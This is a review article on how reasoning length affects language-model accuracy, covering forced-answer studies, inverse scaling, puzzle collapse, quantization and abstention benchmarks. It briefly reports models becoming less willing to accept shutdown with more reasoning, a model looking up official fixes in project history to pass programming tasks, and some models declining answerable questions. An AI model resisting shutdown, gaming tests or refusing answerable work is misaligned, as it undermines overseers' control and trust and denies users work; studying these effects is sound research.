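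The test therefore supports the claim that additional reasoning sometimes makes answers worse, and it rules out sampling noise as the whole explanation. It doesn't show in what share of traces this happens. The average drop of 1.17 points includes the many pairs with no drop, so it could come from a small decline in most traces or a large one in a few. This average also isn't directly comparable with a harm rate of 22% or a loss of 3.6 points, because all three measure different quantities. The test covered only a sample of questions and models because a single trace could require up to 512 extra answers.

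### Reasoning that changes nothing

In most traces that reach a correct answer, further reasoning doesn't change it. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer at up to 40 points in each of 500 traces it had written on MATH-500. In 87.8% of the traces, the model reached a correct answer before the end and gave it at every later cut. In the median such trace, the answer stopped changing about a fifth of the way through.

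The criterion is stricter than the first correct answer, for a reason one example shows. The correct answer to a pie chart problem is 107 degrees. The model first gave that answer at 1,235 tokens, then changed to 106, and gave 107 at every cut from 1,573 tokens onward. Stopping at the first correct answer would have saved tokens, but the model's answer was not yet stable, and a slightly later cut would have produced 106.

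In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of waste without forcing answers. They split each response into steps, found the step where the correct answer first appeared, and divided its position by the total number of steps. A correct answer that first appears at step 12 of 20 gives a ratio of 0.6. On MATH-500, three models continued past that step in more than half of the samples. In one case, the model derived the answer within 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before stopping. Qwen3-8B did no better on this measure than a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters.

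Huang and colleagues calculated the ratio only for responses that ended correctly. The ratio therefore measures verbose overthinking but can't detect harmful overthinking, because the data exclude every trace that reached the correct answer but ended with a wrong one. Their result is compatible with a harm rate of either 3% or 30%.

### Why the estimates differ

Nobody has yet applied the methods of Caldarella and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues to the same traces, so explaining the disagreement still requires some inference. Several explanations are plausible, and the published data allow a rough test of each.

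#### How often the model has to answer

The more often an experiment forces an answer, the more chances a trace has to be correct at least once. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every line, and Qwen3's traces on AIME averaged 373 lines. Zhou and colleagues forced at most eight answers in a trace of 4,096 tokens, and their harm rate counted only traces that were correct by the fourth forced answer.

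They also tested the effect of spacing on 240 traces. Cuts every 1,024 tokens found 5 traces with an early correct answer and a wrong final one, cuts every 512 tokens also found 5, and cuts every 256 found 7. Quadrupling the number of cuts raised the rate from 2.1% to 2.9%. An increase was expected, but this one comes from two traces, and the densest spacing is still far from a cut at every line. Spacing probably explains some of the difference, but it is unknown whether it could explain a tenfold difference.

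#### Lucky guesses

With enough cuts, guessing alone can produce a correct answer. On a four-option question, at least one of ten independent guesses will be right about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3 had to answer each about 126 times. Its forced answers were clearly far from independent, because if they had been independent, oracle stopping would have reached almost 100% instead of 77.9%. But a model that switches among only two or three options would still give the oracle a considerable advantage.

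Caldarella and colleagues reply that the harm rate in their image experiments was higher on free-form questions (0.24) than on multiple-choice questions (0.11), whereas guessing should inflate it most on multiple choice. In their text-only experiments, rates were likewise higher on AIME than on GPQA.

The reply is partly convincing, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer format. The free-form questions also tend to be harder and to produce longer traces, which means more cuts. Qwen3 wrote three times as many lines on AIME as on GPQA. With that many attempts, even a free-form answer can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 373 independent blind guesses would include the right one 31% of the time. A model working on a problem repeats answers far more often than blind guessing would, but it also chooses from far fewer plausible numbers.

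Other data show the opposite pattern. Nguyen and colleagues looked at traces that had a correct answer at the point where various stopping rules would have ended them, and calculated how often answers from later points in the same trace were wrong. The table gives these error rates in percent. AIME and MATH-500 are free-form, and GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice.

| Model | AIME 2026 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
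|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.6 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.8 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen3-8B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 17.3 | 13.1 |

All five models have higher error rates on both multiple-choice benchmarks than on either free-form one. Guessing would produce this pattern, but so might the difference in subjects, since a correct answer in mathematics may be easier to verify, and therefore to keep, than one in biology. A cleaner test would give a model the same questions with and without the options.

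The oracle gains that Nguyen and colleagues report suggest that repeated attempts can raise accuracy even when lucky guesses are unlikely. Their oracle tries a fixed list of token budgets and takes the first that gives a correct answer. On two benchmarks of factual reliability, TruthfulQA and the yes-or-no questions of HaluEval, it raised one model's accuracy from 54.0% to 73.0%. Two random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer 75% of the time, so a gain of this size is unsurprising. But the oracle also raised scores by 9 to 13 points for four of the five models on programming problems, where a blind guess has almost no chance of passing the tests. Each budget gives the model another attempt at writing the program, so some of the gain may come from having several attempts, as in pass@k, and not from stopping at a better time.

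#### Difficulty

A model that answers 95% of questions correctly can't have a harm rate above 5%, because only traces that end wrong can count as harmful. Harder benchmarks leave more room. To remove this effect, one can divide the oracle gain by the share of traces that ended wrong:

| Source | Model and questions | Ended wrong | Oracle gain | Gain as share of wrong endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
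| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 41.7% | 33.3 | 80% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3, GPQA | 44.2% | 22.1 | 50% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | InternS1, GPQA | 35.6% | 20.3 | 57% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, maths and science | 17.6% | 7.0 | 40% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B, maths and science | 41.0% | 11.1 | 27% |
| Zhou and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 22.5% | 2.5 | 11% |
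| Zhou and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 22.7% | 1.8 | 8% |

The adjusted figures still range from 8% to 80%, so room for error isn't the main explanation. OlympiadBench gives a more direct comparison, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model got only 48.8% of those problems right, lower than Qwen3's score on either GPQA or AIME. Yet only 3.8% of its traces had an early correct answer and a wrong final one.

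#### The model

When the method was the same, the choice of model made little difference in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues tested six models from different families, ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and found harm rates between 1.9% and 3.4% on MATH-500. The choice of model made more difference in other subjects. In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, the error rate after a correct answer on GPQA Diamond ranged from 6.0% for Qwen3.5-9B to 19.5% for Gemma. On HaluEval, it ranged from 3.1% for Gemma to 20.6%, so no model was consistently the most stable.

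Differences between models could therefore explain part of the gap on GPQA. They are less convincing as an explanation for a 33.3% harm rate on AIME, where none of the five models exceeded 10% even on the measure that starts from correct answers only. All of these experiments require reading the trace and inserting text into it. Developers of the largest commercial models usually permit neither, so the results may not carry over to those models.

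#### Token caps

When graders mark a reasoning trace wrong because it hit its length cap, the trace counts as harmful overthinking if any answer forced partway through was correct, even if the model never changed its answer.

The scoring of unfinished traces can change measured accuracy greatly. Brown and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 with a cap of 2,560 tokens. Accuracy was 35.9% if unfinished traces counted as wrong and 80.8% if the software forced an answer at the cap. An oracle that compared the forced answers with the unfinished traces would have counted the whole gap of about 45 points as harm. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, the two scores were 93.9% and 95.2%.

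The cap seems to matter much less in the data from Zhou and colleagues. Raising it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens cut the share of traces that reached it from 44% to 11%. The harm rate on the same traces went from 2.5% to 3.3%, a change well within the margin of error, whereas it should have fallen if the lower cap had inflated it. The rate stayed between 1% and 4% under each definition of the final answer they tried.

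Caldarella and colleagues capped traces at the maximum length that each model's developers recommend, where there was one, but don't report how many of their harmful traces reached the cap. The number could be substantial on AIME, where Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B writes about 18,300 tokens per problem on average. Separating the traces that hit the cap from those that ended on their own would show how much of the 33.3% comes from answers that the model abandoned rather than from traces that were cut off.

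## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

Researchers can't force answers from models that hide their traces, but they can vary the length of thinking and compare the final answers. Some set a thinking budget and ask the same questions at each budget. Others let the model decide how long to think, then compare its long traces with its short ones. Only the first method tests the effect of extra thinking directly.

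### Why longer traces are often less accurate

Models tend to write longer traces on harder questions, so their long traces can be less accurate than their short ones even when the extra thinking helps. The survivorship effect can also make extra thinking look harmful when it helps.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 traces for each AIME 2024 problem from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and sorted all 960 into five groups by length. Accuracy fell steadily from the shortest group to the longest. The researchers took this to mean that the extra computation is largely unproductive, but each group pools traces from different problems, so differences in difficulty alone could produce the decline.

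Comparing several runs of the same question controls for question difficulty, but an early mistake can still make a run both longer and wrong. Suppose a model answers one question five times. In four runs it reads the question correctly and gives the right answer after 1,000 tokens. In the fifth it misreads the question, runs into contradictions, and gives a wrong answer after 5,000 tokens. Stopping the fifth run at 1,000 tokens would not have fixed the misreading.

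A set budget avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which runs get more thinking. But a budget is often only an upper limit. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with budgets of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens per request, and the model used a median of 387 and 420 tokens per turn. Equal performance under those two budgets wouldn't show whether longer thinking helps, so experimenters also need to report how many tokens the model used.

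### Tasks where more thinking hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. For Claude and open-weight models, they set a reasoning budget by combining a phrase such as "think harder" with a token limit. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. Larger budgets produced longer traces, though the relationship was modest. They also studied how length varied when they set no budget, by sampling five answers to each question and ranking them from shortest to longest.

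The simplest task asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the researchers inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probability, or pieces of Python code, before the question. Another task used 200 zebra puzzles, in which the model must work out from a list of clues who has which position, job or other property. These are the results for three models:

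| Task | Model | Larger set budget | Longer self-chosen trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with maths distractors | Claude Opus 4 | falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | similar fall |
| | DeepSeek R1 | no comparable fall | falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| | OpenAI o3 | stable | slight fall |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude Opus 4 | rises, falls, then recovers | falls |
| | DeepSeek R1 | falls | falls more sharply |
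| | OpenAI o3 | mostly within the margin of error | falls |

The declines for Claude Opus 4 on the counting task are good evidence that extra thinking can cause errors, because they appear when the researchers set the budget. With code as the distractor, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3's rose with more thinking. R1's 40-point fall appears only when the model chose how long to think, so it may mean that confused runs last longer. Gema and colleagues conclude from the zebra puzzles that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own length than when someone sets a budget, but longer confused runs could explain that result too. The longest traces contained excessive hypothesis testing and self-doubt, which could have caused the failure or been a response to being stuck.

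In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4's budget grew, its predictions relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Giving the model 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely removed the problem. Qwen3-32B, however, improved with a larger budget.

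Familiar wording also misled the models. One question is worded like the birthday paradox, a well-known probability problem, but asks only how many rooms there are. The models often recognized the paradox and applied its complicated solution. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

The researchers also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and R1's barely changed. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

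Gema and colleagues built their main tasks to expose this weakness, and the models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results therefore show that inverse scaling exists, but not how common it is. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on 2026 models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant or misleading text to 11 benchmarks and also found lower accuracy in longer traces. However, it tested models from 2025, and the models chose how long to reason, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as other comparisons of this kind.

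### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) kept the budget fixed and varied difficulty by changing the size of four puzzles. A simulator checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

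The researchers let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models use up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, non-reasoning models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to use fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles got harder, although most were well below their limit. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

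Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment counted output limits as reasoning failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that the original paper had marked models wrong on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution.

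Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. Their main reply on the Tower of Hanoi is that models fail long before they reach the token limit. Accuracy collapses at around seven or eight disks, although an eight-disk solution has only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. The first illegal move typically comes around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, but suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the start.

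Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete a 31-move solution about 73% of the time but a 255-move solution only about 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues found that R1's accuracy still collapsed at temperature 0, so randomness in sampling isn't the main cause. But a model can also make occasional errors at temperature 0, and these would still add up over hundreds of moves.

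Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the pressure on output length, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The River Crossing results don't support a general collapse as puzzles get larger. The main objections don't account for the Tower of Hanoi failure in models from 2025.

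No repetition of these puzzles on 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest recent test is by Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.4 shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked which of two people was in front. They also gave it a reworded version of each problem, with some statements reversed ("Bob is behind Amy"). The table shows accuracy in percent:

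| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

More effort nearly eliminated errors on the smaller problems but did not help on the largest ones, which had 2,048 people and were reworded. At low effort, the model wrote an average of only 910 tokens on these largest problems, compared with 1,545 on the smaller ones. This resembles the falling effort that Shojaee and colleagues saw, but at high effort the model wrote over 16,000 tokens and still got only 65% right, without hitting a token limit. The comparison between sizes is imperfect because the wording also differs. The task is also easier than it looks, because the question always concerns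 the people at the two ends of the line, so a single relevant statement is enough to answer it.

### Traces that never finish

Some traces never reach an answer because the model repeats itself. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem. Lee, Dai and colleagues, citing that paper, say loops are common at low temperatures. Repeated text becomes part of the model's input, which can make further repetition more likely, and at a low temperature the model is unlikely to choose a different token that would break the cycle. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper for the finding that smaller models and those trained on a larger model's outputs are especially prone to looping.

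Other traces reach the cap after the model has found the answer. Lee, Dai and colleagues describe two AIME 2025 problems on which Nemotron stated the correct answer in its trace, abandoned it for other approaches, and used up its tokens without giving a final answer. The correct answer was already in the trace, so detecting this didn't require forcing the model to answer. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

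A larger budget could help a trace that was still making progress when it hit the cap, but would probably only prolong one that was looping.

### Quantized models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, while a 3-bit weight has eight, so heavy quantization rounds the weights coarsely.

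Lotfi and colleagues tested five reasoning models before and after quantization. Mild quantization, such as 4-bit weights, largely preserved accuracy and trace length. In the most extreme result, quantizing a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model to 3 bits with AWQ reduced its accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average trace from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Another 3-bit method did less damage, with 71.6% accuracy and traces of 6,800 tokens. Larger models also held up better, with a 14-billion-parameter model losing only 4% average accuracy under 3-bit AWQ.

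The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the small model's errors, after checking that it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted an error as overthinking if the model reached the correct solution in its trace but didn't give it as its final answer. Overthinking accounted for 19 of the original model's 72 errors (26%) and 139 of the 3-bit AWQ version's 265 errors (52%).

As a share of all 500 problems, those counts are 3.8% and 27.8%. The original model's 3.8% is close to the harm rates of 1.9% to 3.4% that Zhou and colleagues found on MATH-500 with forced answers, despite the completely different method. The same model can thus have a low or very high rate of lost answers on the same benchmark, depending on how an operator compresses it. The 27.8% includes traces that never gave a final answer, so not all of these errors come from the model changing its answer.

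To find out why quantization lengthens traces, the researchers gave the original and quantized models identical text and compared their probabilities for the next token. The models differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and where the original model's own prediction was uncertain. They differed least at mathematical symbols. Like rounding differences between runs, quantization most easily changes the choice of token when two tokens are almost equally likely, and one of those tokens is often a word that reopens the reasoning.

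Lotfi and colleagues then subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of 50 such words, making the model less likely to choose them. This shortened traces by 12% to 23% on average and mostly preserved or improved accuracy. For the 3-bit AWQ model on MATH-500, it cut overthinking errors by up to 58% and raised accuracy by up to 14.2%. Penalizing random words had no consistent effect, so the choice of words matters. The experiment is better evidence that excessive doubt causes errors than the correlation between long traces and low accuracy, because the researchers changed the doubt directly. But the model remained far less accurate than before quantization, so doubt explains only part of the lost accuracy.

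### Switching too soon

Wang and colleagues describe the opposite fault, underthinking, in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025). Underthinking means abandoning a promising line of reasoning before following it far enough. The trace can still be long, because the model may start and drop many approaches. Stopping earlier would not help, since the fix is to continue with one of them.

Underthinking is hard to measure from the words in a trace. Lee, Dai and colleagues found that phrases announcing a change of approach, such as "let me try another way", were more than four times as common in wrong traces as in correct ones. But wrong traces also tend to be longer, so any phrase has more chances to appear in them. Among traces of similar length, repeatedly calculating the same number was a better sign of failure. In the shortest group, this happened 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces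 and 4.9 times in correct ones. Counting phrases also doesn't show whether a model dropped a promising approach or sensibly left a dead end.

The researchers also trained Nemotron to avoid moving away from correct answers. Their method rewards the parts of a trace that lead to a correct answer and penalizes the parts that lead away from one. Compared with a similar training method without this feature, it reduced announced changes of approach by 41% and raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%. However, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5% on AIME 2025, where they report that the model lost correct answers most often, so fewer changes of approach do not guarantee better answers.

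### When a longer budget helps

Extra thinking helps most when a model makes mistakes it can correct. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and found that both were right 96% to 99% of the time when their traces contained no detected failure. The reasoning models gained their advantage by making fewer errors or recovering from more of them. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark that the paper classes as pattern matching, the reasoning models did worse than the ordinary ones.

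Tests of 2026 models at different effort settings show a similar dependence on the task. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) covers 180 long tasks that require spatial skills, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) asks which meaning a word has in context, and *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests judgment in research and engineering. The scores are in percent:

| Source | Model | Lowest effort tested | Highest effort tested |
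|---|---|---|---|
| *Mine Odyssey* | Claude Opus 5 | 35.0 | 50.6 |
| *The Tasteful Agent*, research questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.8 | 54.5 |
| *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | GPT-5 Nano | 77.0 | 84.3 |
| *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | Grok 4.3 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2 | 91.8 |

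The large gains occur where the model had substantial room to improve, and the two declines are too small to be good evidence of harm. But room to improve doesn't guarantee that more reasoning will help. Luna's scores on engineering questions did not change with effort. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while Qwen3.8 reasoned at length and still scored low.

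The gain per extra token also shrinks as effort increases. In *Mine Odyssey*, going from low to medium effort added 4.4 points for 28,300 extra tokens per task, while going from high to maximum added 6.1 points for 105,100. Muennighoff and colleagues had found earlier, in *s1*, that the gains from longer thinking eventually flatten out or are limited by the model's context window.

A higher average score can hide tasks that a model no longer solves. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models and found that each failed some tasks at its highest effort that it had solved at its lowest. On 89 computer-terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. However, the model attempted each task only once per setting, and a separate check with four runs found such reversals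 about as often as chance would produce them. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that extra effort made the model worse at those tasks.

The effort setting can also change what a model does, not just how long it thinks. On one programming benchmark, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

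## Tests of whether models know when not to answer

A model should stop and abstain when a question has no answer, because more thinking cannot help. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separates questions that nobody could answer as posed from well-posed questions that a particular model will get wrong. For example, "When did the war end?" is unanswerable without knowing which war, while a hard integral has an answer that a small model may have almost no chance of finding.

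For a well-posed question, the decision to abstain depends on the probability that the final answer will be correct. Abstaining partway through a trace mainly saves tokens, because a system that can finish the trace can still decline to answer at the end.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, only some of which a model should answer. The paper describes six situations that call for abstention: nobody knows the answer, the question contains a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a necessary fact, or the user's intent is unclear. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers took questions from GPQA,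 GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MMLU and deleted everything before the final question.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention, broadly defined to include caveats and partial answers. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. A model that declined every question would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high.

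The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If its error rate is 12% in both directions, it would measure a true difference of 20 points between two models as about 15. The sample contained only responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge's accuracy on reasoning models is less certain.

Recall ranged from near zero on one medical dataset to near 100% on a set of questions with unknown answers. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than small ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they were worse even in mathematics and science.

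Two other results support the general claim, which otherwise rests on only two pairs of models. The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention improved in most situations during the early stages, then got worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The researchers also capped the thinking of s1.1, one of the two reasoning models, at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy improved, but recall stayed flat on the altered GSM8K questions and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. Because the researchers set the limits, the difficulty of the questions can't explain this pattern. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

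### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied how long models think about questions that lack necessary information. Some of their questions contain undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" Others pair a story with a question from a different problem, or leave out one necessary fact. These are the results for GSM8K problems with and without the missing fact:

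| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, fact missing | Abstained when fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (ordinary) | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5-32B (reasoning) | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

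All four reasoning models wrote at least twice as much when the fact was missing, and three of them abstained much less often than the ordinary models. The exception, o1, abstained more often than GPT-4o on all four question sets. Reasoning training therefore does not necessarily make abstention worse, but OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to explain the difference.

The models often detected the problem. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check each step of the traces for doubts about whether the question was solvable. It found such doubts in 95.5% of R1's traces on the altered GSM8K questions, on average by the second step. Kirichenko and colleagues also found more expressions of uncertainty in the traces than in the final answers. But Fan and colleagues don't report how often R1's traces contained the same doubts on complete questions. If nearly all of them did, a doubt is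 weak evidence that a fact is missing.

Training on a few responses from a reasoning model can make another model less likely to abstain. After Fan and colleagues trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, the Qwen model wrote longer responses and abstained less often on GSM8K questions with a missing fact.

AbstentionBench allowed 4,000 tokens of reasoning before forcing an answer. This limit probably cut off many of s1.1's traces, because the model averaged about 5,000 tokens on GSM8K questions with a missing fact. But the limit can't fully explain s1.1's low recall, because the model abstained on only 16% of these questions in Fan and colleagues' test.

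### Models from 2026

Nobody appears to have published AbstentionBench scores for the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from tests that involve images. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models use tools to answer questions about changes in satellite imagery. Twelve of the questions lack sufficient evidence, and each model attempted them three times. The benchmark also contains questions that require recognizing something in an image and questions that a model can answer by calculation. The table shows how often five of the models abstained:

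| Model | Insufficient evidence (36 runs) | Recognition questions | Calculation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs where they should have. Astra would rank first if models were judged only on recall, the share of those runs in which they abstained. But some of the ten also declined many questions that have answers. Astra declined 25 recognition questions on all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Astra usually gave up after two tool calls, mostly without looking at an image.

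*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports less favourable results. It pairs 6,069 images with instructions for a robot, many of which the robot can't carry out as given. The best of six models abstained 39.0% of the time. The models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned an object missing from the scene, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 abstain less, as a larger thinking budget did for s1.1. At least some models from 2026 therefore still fail to abstain when they should, while others abstain too readily.

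### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model knows 70 answers and has no idea about the other 30. If it abstains on those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it scores 77.5 on average and ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gives an average of 22.5 wrong answers.

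Rewards like R1-Zero's create the same incentive during training, because they treat an abstention as a mistake. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) for the point that reinforcement learning can make guessing the best strategy.

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

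p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. In the example above, the model that abstains still scores 70, but the guesser now averages 10. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and at t = 0 there is no penalty, as on an ordinary benchmark.

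The right threshold depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. The rule requires a good estimate of p. At t = 0.75, a model that answers whenever it is 80% confident, but is right only 60% of the time in those cases, loses 0.6 points per answer on average.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to estimate p is to ask the model how confident it is. Its stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. Calibration isn't enough for good abstention decisions. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

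Longer reasoning can also raise accuracy while making calibration worse. Suppose more thinking raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70% and its average stated confidence from 65% to 90%. The model makes fewer mistakes, but if it answers whenever its stated confidence is at least 75%, it would now give many answers that it should have withheld.

Damani and colleagues developed a training method that rewards calibrated confidence, called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Arora and colleagues use as a point of comparison. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

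Y − (Y − q)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence equals p. When p is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns an average of 0.36, while stating 0.9 earns 0.27. Stating p earns an average of p², so the model also gets more reward for finding answers that are more likely to be right. The software then abstains by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold.

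Researchers can also infer a model's confidence from its behaviour. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared several such signals with the share of other models that got each problem wrong. On two sets of mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.53 to 0.56 for how much a model's answer changed when researchers reworded the problem, 0.49 to 0.57 for the length of its solution, and only 0.24 to 0.26 for the average uncertainty of its next-token predictions.

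The stronger signals still tracked difficulty among problems the model had answered correctly, so a rule for abstaining based on them would tend to withhold correct answers to hard questions.

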